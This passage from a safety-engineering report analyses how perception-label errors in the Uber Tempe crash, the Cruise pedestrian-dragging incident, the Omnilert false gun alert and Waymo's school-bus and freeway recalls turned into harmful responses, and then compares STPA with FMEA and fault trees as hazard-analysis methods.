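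Discarding her earlier positions only partly explains the wrong predictions. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed "bicycle", and the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The goal assigned with the label apparently outweighed a second of sideways movement. Keeping her earlier positions would have helped only if the software had also let them override that goal.

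A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a pedestrian's observed movement that they would cross, but only while it kept labeling them a pedestrian. NTSB writes that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not account for jaywalkers. But the rules NTSB describes are for predicting paths, so they don't explain why the classifier mislabeled her.

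The software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed, because Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software also delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

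Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. If the software had braked immediately within its limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 50 km/h, because the braking took more than a second to build up. Under Uber's later limit, which lets deceleration rise by 20 m/s² each second, the car would have hit her at roughly 35 km/h. Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

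The time the software lost earlier mattered more. At 72 km/h, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within its original braking limits, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before impact. The software had first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, 3.5 seconds before the car had to brake.

Uber also relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB thinks an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the software did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes, even though the rules depended on her most during the second that followed.

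Volvo had built its own emergency braking into the car, a separate safety layer of the kind the Simplex architecture calls for. Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving. According to both companies, the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have worked.

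After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on, removed the delay and made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how Uber replayed the crash data through the new software. In the replay, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. The new version had other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping past positions helped. Uber also reported that false hard braking didn't increase without the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

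Every method looks good in hindsight, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can find it in a table. It is much harder to know whether analysts would have noticed that entry among hundreds of others beforehand. An error table would have included an intermittent label, and probably "other" in place of "pedestrian", but analysts would not have learned from either entry that the system discarded positions.

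STPA points more directly to the delay, because holding back the brakes when someone is in the car's path is an unsafe control action, even if there is a good reason for it. Analysts would also have had to ask what the software needs to know about people who cross the road outside a crosswalk. A team could have used the third view's calculations to discover how little the car could do in its last 1.2 seconds. But a model that leaves out jaywalkers assigns them no risk, and a Markov chain whose states record only the current label can't represent the loss of earlier positions.

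### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and a law firm to review how the company had responded. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines their timelines:

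| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −38.3 | The robotaxi starts tracking the woman |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her; after this it recognises her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane, about 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.3 | It labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | It commands braking and steering |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and labels the collision a side impact |
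| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the label led to the pullover. One subsystem both detected a collision and selected the car's response, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Cruise reports Exponent's finding that the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because it had classified the collision as a side impact. An error in the map contributed to this dangerous maneuver, which was also pointless because the car was already in the outermost lane, a fact the map did not show.

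The classifier had to judge the impact when its information was worst. It relied on where the software had tracked objects just before the collision, and the car's own body hid much of the woman from the lidar. As in Perception Simplex, the software had braked because something occupied the space ahead, without needing to know what it was. But choosing what to do after the collision depends heavily on whether the obstacle was a person and where that person is now.

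There were other clues, including the woman's lower legs, which were in a side camera's view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The dragging ended because her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault and stopped the car. Without the slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise says the car "unavoidably struck her" in the first impact, but Koopman cites Exponent's calculation that it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Koopman seems right that the impact was physically avoidable, but the software would have had to react almost instantly. The case against the pullover is much stronger. The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second, and it was already moving again when remote operators connected, within five seconds of the impact.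 Koopman recommends that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote help, and not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it.

Waiting holds up traffic, and Cruise had already drawn a lot of criticism for robotaxis that blocked roads, but dragging a person is far worse. Suppose it is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until an operator has looked. By the threshold rule from Flores and colleagues, the car should then drive off only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. The car had just hit something and lost track of a pedestrian, so its software probably could not have justified an estimate that low.

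After three weeks of reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise concluded that this subsystem could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over 200 million miles, a distance Waymo's robotaxis have now passed, that would mean between 2 and 20 such collisions. Cruise made this estimate only after the accident, when it knew which situation to simulate.

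The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October, but did not say whether the update corrected the label, the rule or both. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five of the conflicts were collisions, three of which caused injuries. Cruise had stopped operating by then, so the fix has not had a long test on the road.

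STPA looks strongest here, again in hindsight. "The car moves while a person is under it" is an obvious unsafe control action, so the car's process model has to record whether anyone is there. Analysts would have found that the sensors around the car could not reliably detect a person there. They would not have had to imagine the Nissan, which matters because, according to Koopman, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing the tracking problem.

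Analysts who start from errors could easily have listed "front impact labelled as side impact". But they might have rated it as minor, since the car ends up stationary at the side of the road either way. Calculating the risk would have required error rates for collisions that had hardly ever happened. And if Cruise had estimated beforehand that there would be one collision per 10 million to 100 million miles, it might well have accepted the risk.

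### Baltimore County, October 2025

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, which searches security camera images for guns. The official account of what happened at Kenwood High School is Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police and a county councilman. Under the written procedure, the school system's safety office reviews every alert and notifies the police if it validates the alert. Nobody takes further action if the office cancels it. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

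On 20 October 2025, the statement gives this sequence:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two school safety officials and a police department official review it and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer. Because it is after school hours, the officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23: the first officer arrives, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

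The reviewers caught the classifier's error within two minutes, and the police arrived 17 minutes after that. The Banner, a local news outlet, reported the account of one student, Taki Allen, who said officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only a Doritos bag.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the cancellation had no effect. The Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the second text, which announced the cancellation. The principal also tried to reach safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

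The report also became more certain as people passed it on. It began as an image for review, but by the time it reached the officers, it described a person with a weapon. The police department's representative had helped cancel the alert, but the officers who drove to the school were acting on a different message.

It is unclear what the classifier reacted to. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general found that the software reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag of chips. If the inspector general is right, adding pictures of snack bags to the training data would not help much.

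Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) reports that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), Omnilert's own reviewers had looked at the image and passed it on. The school statement doesn't mention this review, but *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) also describes company staff who check alerts before schools see them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

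The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's thousands of alerts had required a call to the police. This is a good reason not to read the 90% as nine chances in ten, though it doesn't disprove the 90%, because the finding covers alerts with any score.

There are so many false alerts that cancelling them is most of the safety office's work, and each cancellation has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. Fifteen people got the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling for a response, every 1,000 false alerts would bring one or two needless police visits. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

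The school system responded mostly with training and reminders, which may help but leave the principal's phone, the second text and the call to the precinct unchanged. A stronger fix would show the alert's current status on the same screen as the image, and have whoever takes the call check that status before sending officers. The students are asking for something similar. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, they want a court to bar the county from using the system until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

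An error table would certainly have included false alarms, since nearly all the alerts were false. It would probably have listed the safety office's review, which did work, as the remedy and gone no further. The county could have used the calculation to work out how many cancellations to expect, but not how often people would overlook one, because nobody had measured that.

STPA covers people's beliefs as well as software, so it is well suited to finding a missed cancellation. But under the written procedure, only the safety office calls the police, so analysts who drew the control structure from that procedure would have left out the route the report took. To find it, they would have had to ask principals what they'd do if an alert showed a student who seemed to be holding a gun and nobody in the safety office answered the phone.

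### Five interface failures

In all three incidents, the classifier's error did its damage because of what happened between the label and the response. Five kinds of failure account for most of this:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Where it happened | How to test for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable label | The label for one object keeps changing, and the response starts again each time | Tempe: "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" | Alternate the labels and check that the car still brakes in time |
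| Lost memory | The system discards earlier information that it still needs | Tempe: Herzberg's earlier positions. San Francisco: the woman the car had been tracking | Change or remove a label partway through an approach |
| Missing category | A dangerous situation has no label or no rule | Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crossing. San Francisco: a person under the car | List the dangerous situations and look for the label and rule that cover each one |
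| Wrong default | When information is missing, the system assumes that all is well | Tempe: "other" objects stay still. San Francisco: the car may move although it has lost track of the woman | Withhold the information and see what the system does |
| Cancellation not received | Someone who can still act does not learn that a label was withdrawn | Baltimore County: the principal overlooks the second text | Send a practice alert, cancel it a minute later and see who still acts on it |

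The categories overlap. For example, a car that has lost track of someone has to fall back on a default, so lost memory can turn a bad default into an accident. The list leaves out plain classifier errors, such as reading a front impact as a side impact, because the interface has to withstand them. None of the tests requires retraining the classifier, and most don't require running it. Engineers can feed invented labels to the response policy, and a school system can run a drill.

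## What happens when only one side changes? Waymo's recalls

A response policy that was safe with one version of a classifier may be unsafe with the next, so engineers have to repeat their interface tests after every update. Waymo ran into this problem in 2025, when some of its cars began driving past stopped school buses after the company changed how its software predicts what other road users will do.

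### The school bus recall

An American school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait until the signals stop. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains to NHTSA why its cars sometimes drove on too early:

1. The car stopped or slowed for the bus, as it should.
2. The software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do.
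3. It then concluded that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. A feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles made it drive on.

Waymo had already built the feature in step 4 to avoid holding up public buses and school buses. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed the prediction method and reached most of the cars in mid-September. Waymo does not say what was wrong with the new predictions. Perhaps the software predicted that the bus would soon pull out and treated the waiting car as an obstacle.

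In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why its cars were passing buses more often. They installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The fix reordered the priorities so that staying stopped for a signalling bus now comes before getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo does not mention undoing the change to the predictions.

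It is also unclear from the filing which parts were learned and which were written by hand. Waymo writes that the software "reasoned that it should proceed", which could describe a written rule or a learned planner. Either way, the fault required both parts. The new predictions would have been harmless here if nothing had acted on them, and the old feature had done no known harm of this kind until they triggered it.

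### Repairing one side or both

An invented example shows how much each repair can achieve. Suppose a bus loads children for 30 seconds, and the software checks once a second whether the car is blocking it. The old predictor wrongly outputs "blocking" in one check in 10,000, and the new one in one check in 100. Under the old rule, the car drives on after any "blocking" result, while the new rule keeps it stopped as long as it recognises the bus's signals. At one stop in 100, the car fails to recognise them and the old rule applies.

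| Predictor | Rule | Stops at which the car passes the bus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 0.3% |
| New | Old | 26% |
| New | New | 0.26% |
| Old | New | 0.003% |

These figures assume independent errors. If a wrong answer lasted for the whole stop, the new predictor with the old rule would pass the bus at 1% of stops, still 100 times the old predictor's rate under the same assumption.

A team that compared only the overall accuracy of the two versions could easily approve the new predictor. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a loading school bus, and the update cuts the error rate in all other checks from 5% to 4%. Overall accuracy then rises by about one percentage point, even though the car becomes nearly 90 times as likely to pass a loading bus.

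Changing the rule brings the risk back to about its old level, but safety now depends on recognising the signals. Before the change, the recognition rate made no difference once the car had stopped.

### A remote worker's wrong answer

About two months after Waymo finished installing the fix, one of its cars passed a school bus for a different reason. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving on an undivided street in Austin, Texas. A bus facing the other way had stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

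The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker answered, and there was no crash.

The worker acted as a second classifier, choosing one of two labels. The choice was wrong, and the car apparently treated it like a label from its own software. Reordering the priorities doesn't help here, because staying put comes first only if the bus is signalling. In Baltimore County, people correctly cancelled a false alarm but the cancellation went unnoticed, whereas in Austin the car acted on a mistaken correction.

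The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It also hasn't reported what the worker could see or how often workers give wrong answers. The workers' error rate matters as much as the software's, and a team should measure it on the images that cars send. If cars send images only when the software's confidence is low, those images will be harder than average.

When a car asks whether a bus is signalling, one "No" from a worker may not be enough to justify passing it. Suppose passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason. By the threshold rule from Flores and colleagues, the car should move only if the chance that the bus is signalling is below about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the bus is signalling in half the cases where a car asks, and that workers answer wrongly one time in 100. After one "No", the chance that the bus is signalling is still 1%, ten times the threshold.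 A second, independent "No" lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. But two workers who look at the same poor image may well make the same mistake, so it would be safer for the car to wait until the bus leaves.

### Did the fix work?

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. These early complaints are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November and some of those cars may not have had it yet.

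*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025), cites 19 incidents that the district had documented by late November. When the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the district's total had reached 23 incidents (Education Week, 2026). The incidents had become less frequent but had not stopped.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the recall did. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA's written statement that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency will also look for the causes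 of the later incidents.

The fix may have helped even if "a majority" of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, and nearly a year passed between then and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and the fix had changed nothing, roughly 80% of the incidents would have come afterwards, even allowing for school holidays. A bare majority would therefore mean that the fix helped, and more so if the fleet grew, while a share of 90% would suggest that it did very little. Without the count, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which share is closer.

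Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on someone seeing the robotaxi.

The incidents may also have several causes. NHTSA began investigating because of one in Atlanta in which, it says, a car stopped and then drove around the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo said the lights and stop sign were not visible to the car. If so, a new order of priorities would not have prevented that incident.

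### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's four recalls in 2026 involve other combinations of detection and response:

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | What Waymo changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Detected possible flooding and slowed, but might not stop | Where and when the cars drive |
| Freeway construction, June | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | Recognition, priorities and speed |
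| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | No final remedy yet; the cars stay off freeways |
| Manual traffic control, November | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software |

The May and June figures come from Waymo's filings. For November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 vehicles for each recall, and *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) attributes the same number to the closed-lane filing. Another report gave 3,871, the number in the June filing.

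Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The software correctly detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car drove on at reduced speed.

Slowing down is a compromise between stopping and carrying on, like braking gently after a first "pedestrian" label. But a car that slows down and then drives into deep water can still lose control. A team that uses an intermediate response should check what happens if the car does nothing more.

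Waymo's interim remedy kept the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, without changing the detection or the response. Waymo made this change the same day, but it relies on weather data and maps to predict where the water will be. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo that it still had to describe a final remedy.

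On freeways, it is harder to tell which side failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a fault in the response and the second a fault in perception.

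Waymo then changed both sides. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. By 29 June, all its driverless cars had the new software. Yet according to Rivers, there were eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide. Changing everything at once was reasonable because road workers were at risk, but Waymo has not said which change addressed which fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the later incidents came from perception, priorities or something new.

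The recall on manual traffic control followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. This looks like the memory loss seen in Tempe and San Francisco, if the car dropped the instruction because it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

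The field for the cause is blank in all three filings, which cover school buses, floods and freeway construction. The defect descriptions partly explain the cause, but none identifies a component as learned or hand-written. An outside analyst can therefore tell what the cars did wrong, and sometimes which function was responsible, but not whether the remedy was new training data or an edited rule.

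### What to analyse again after an update

After changing a classifier or predictor, engineers need to find every rule that uses its output, including rules they have not changed. An STPA control structure helps if it shows where each prediction goes. With one, Waymo's engineers would have followed the new predictions to the feature for priority vehicles and asked when moving out of the way would be unsafe. A loading school bus is an obvious answer, since the feature was partly meant for school buses.

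They also need to compare error rates separately for each dangerous situation because, as the invented example shows, the error rate in a rare situation can get much worse while the average improves. For school buses, this comparison requires enough recordings of buses loading to measure an error that occurs in perhaps one check in 100.

Another check works even if nobody has thought of school buses. Engineers can replay the same recorded drives through the old and new software and count how often each rule is triggered. If the feature for priority vehicles makes cars start moving much more often in the new software, someone should look at those cases before the release. Once the new software drives differently from the old, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen next, but the replay would still reveal the first wrong decision to move.

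After changing a rule, engineers should examine the inputs it now depends on. For the school bus fix, these include the detection of lights and stop arms, and remote workers' answers. Reordering priorities can also create a new conflict. For example, if an ambulance is stuck behind a Waymo car waiting for a school bus, the old order favoured letting the ambulance through, but the new one may keep the car where it is. Staying put is probably right while children are crossing, but someone should decide that in advance.

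Limits on where the cars drive need the same attention. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, they drive more miles on other roads, which have more crossings and school buses, so error rates per mile measured before the change no longer describe the fleet's risk.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's main reply to criticism is that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company reported twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo also argues in the school bus filing that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

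That last argument has some force, because a car that passes a bus illegally but brakes for children is less dangerous than a distracted driver who passes one. But it relies on the car to detect and avoid people without the added protection of stopping for the bus. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street, according to Claims Journal. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. That collision, which NHTSA is investigating separately, shows that detecting and avoiding people cannot prevent every collision with a child, though it doesn't show that the car drove badly.

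Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers around school buses. Waymo told Axios that it believed the November update made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. Koopman estimates that the cars' record of violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A reader replied under Koopman's post that a car that is worse in a few rare situations may still be worth having if it saves lives overall. That is a good argument for keeping robotaxis on the road, but it does not justify releasing an update without checking those situations.

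Koopman's stronger point is that if the school bus failures were new, Waymo's earlier miles were driven with different software and did not predict them. Waymo confirmed in its filing that the behaviour was new. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, just before the release that caused the failures.

The cars were then driving two million miles a week, so they covered roughly 18 million miles on the faulty release before the fix was fully installed. The 12 citations therefore amount to about one per 1.5 million miles. A team would need to drive about three times that distance, or 4.5 million miles, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one citation. Waymo's fleet could do that in just over two weeks, but it would be driving on public roads while children were getting off the buses.

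Waiting for the fleet's driving to reveal a fault takes too long when the fault is rarer and more serious. If an update caused one serious injury per 100 million miles, the same fleet would need to drive for nearly three years to have a 95% chance of revealing the problem, but Waymo replaced the August release within three months.

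## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

STPA has found hazards that other methods missed, and vice versa. STPA's developers report a clear advantage, while the more independent comparisons show a small one or none. Very little of this evidence concerns learned perception.

### Studies of learned perception

The most relevant application of STPA is by Acar Celik, Cârlan and colleagues (SAFECOMP 2022), who used it to derive safety requirements for the learned perception component of a system that avoids collisions with pedestrians. Nouri, Berger and Törner write in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) that the study's control structure also included the actuators and the human-machine interface. They consider these parts irrelevant to the perception component and a distraction for its analysts.

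Whether the parts of the system outside the classifier are a distraction depends on what the team wants to find. In the invented braking system, a single "other" label releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian. An analyst can find that flaw only if the analysis includes the response policy and the brakes.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that combine STPA with machine learning, 11 of them about automated road vehicles. All 31 produced safety requirements, but only four produced test cases. All but two modelled only the system in operation and left out data collection and training. The survey is incomplete because it omits the SAFECOMP study.

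### DeepSTPA

Qi and colleagues responded to the survey with DeepSTPA. It extends the control structure to cover the developers' work, from preparing training data to deployment, and the layers inside the network. It also uses guide words from HILLS, such as "incomplete" and "perturbed".

Qi and colleagues' published example is an emergency braking system whose network learned by trial and error when to brake. The network chooses the braking action itself, so the example has no hand-written response policy and offers little evidence about the interface between a label and a rule. A second case study, on an object detector for underwater vehicles, is closer to learned perception, but it appears on the project's website rather than in the paper.

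The paper gives five examples of unsafe control actions. Plain STPA would easily find one of them, in which the component does not give the correct braking signal. Two are developers' mistakes, such as leaving a secondary goal out of the formula that scores the network's actions during training. The other two are problems inside the network, such as a layer that extracts too little information from its input.

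Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the problems inside the network are causes, not unsafe control actions. DeepSTPA's list of unsafe control actions is longer partly because it includes these causes.

The resulting requirements are also weak. For one of the problems inside the network, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, replaying past experience, and more frequent rewards. This is standard advice for training such a network, and the training stage they describe already includes a store of past experience to replay. None of the four requirements sets a limit that a tester could check, such as how late the car may brake.

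Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than plain STPA. Their evidence is a table in which they rate plain STPA as identifying hazards "Partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "Comprehensively", without counting the hazards either method found. The plain STPA results come from an analysis of a simpler braking system by Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, so the system and the analysts changed along with the method. Sun, Li and Zio judged the four methods using a theory of why people adopt new technology, which can help a company choose a method its engineers will use but does not measure how many real hazards the method finds.

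DeepSTPA is still somewhat useful as a reminder to include the developers as controllers. Plain STPA allows this too, and analysts in two of the surveyed papers did it, but most evidently don't. In the invented system, the classifier labelled a man with a bicycle "other" because few training images showed people pushing bicycles. An analyst who had included data collection in the control structure would be more likely to ask who decides which images to collect. However, Qi and colleagues themselves rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult than plain STPA.

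### Suppliers who cannot see the driving rules

A carmaker may buy its object detector from a supplier that never sees the driving rules. In early 2023, Nouri and colleagues, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, interviewed 14 safety experts who averaged 15 years in the car industry. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details, and eight said that suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios. Such a supplier can't complete the first step of STPA, because it does not know which hazards its labels could contribute to.

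Nouri and colleagues propose a version called Sub-STPA. The carmaker analyses the whole function and passes requirements to the supplier, which uses them to analyse only its own part of the system. For a camera-based object detector, this reduces the control structure from eight elements to two. Nouri and colleagues infer that analysing the whole system would take about four times the effort, but this estimate is based on the number of elements, not on measured time.

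The experts then saw both methods without being told which was the original, and 11 of the 14 recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier of this kind. But they gave their opinions without carrying out an analysis, so the study does not show how many hazards a supplier would find.

Sub-STPA could easily miss the problem of alternating labels in the invented braking system. A label that switches between "pedestrian" and "vehicle" may look like a minor error to the supplier. Only someone who knows that the policy restarts its count whenever the label changes can tell that the car will not brake. The carmaker therefore has to find the problem itself and give the supplier a requirement for label stability.

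Later papers apply STPA to new systems. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* applies it to a medical robot, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced AI models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies it to software with learned components and uses a language model to help the analyst. None of these papers appears to repeat DeepSTPA's comparison or to test Sub-STPA.

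### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

The strongest claims come from STPA's developers. Leveson and Thomas say that in some evaluations, only STPA found the cause of a past accident that the analysts hadn't been told about. One such test seems to have involved a reactor's emergency coolant system. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list it as a blind study, run for the Electric Power Research Institute, of which methods could identify the accident. This is a good design, but a single accident can't rank the methods, because a method that finds only half of all accident causes would still pass such a test half the time.

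*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA were done by STPA's developers or people who had worked with them. In one of these comparisons, STPA produced 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official analyses of a new procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean. The number alone doesn't show whether those requirements matter.

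Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a proper experiment with 21 students in three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once each, on three different systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours for each analysis, and did not know what the researchers expected to find. The averages were:

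| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of all requirement types | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 40% | 88 |

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", isn't recall in the usual sense. Its three shares add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if two methods had found the same requirement and the total had counted it once. So either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the total counts duplicates separately, in which case the column only compares the lengths of the lists. The formula also ignores whether a requirement would prevent an accident.

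Part of STPA's lead also comes from the extra time it took. Its lists were 36% longer than FMEA's, but it produced only about 10% more entries per minute of work. Its lead in the number of requirement types, which is harder to inflate by splitting entries, was small. The experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each method, and the participants were students, who may not work like professionals. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had also developed software for STPA, though their result may still be right.

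Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes, much like the invented system. One researcher analysed it with STPA. A second researcher, who had not seen the results, then applied FMEA to the same documents. Neither had a time limit, and they estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21, with no major difference in the types of hazard.

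The researcher who had done the STPA analysis then matched the two lists, and the other checked the matches. Even this step affects the result. The text of the paper counts 13 shared hazards, but two of the STPA entries each match two FMEA entries. Counting each of those pairs as one hazard gives different figures:

| Found by | Count in the text | With the pairs merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods | 13 | 11 |
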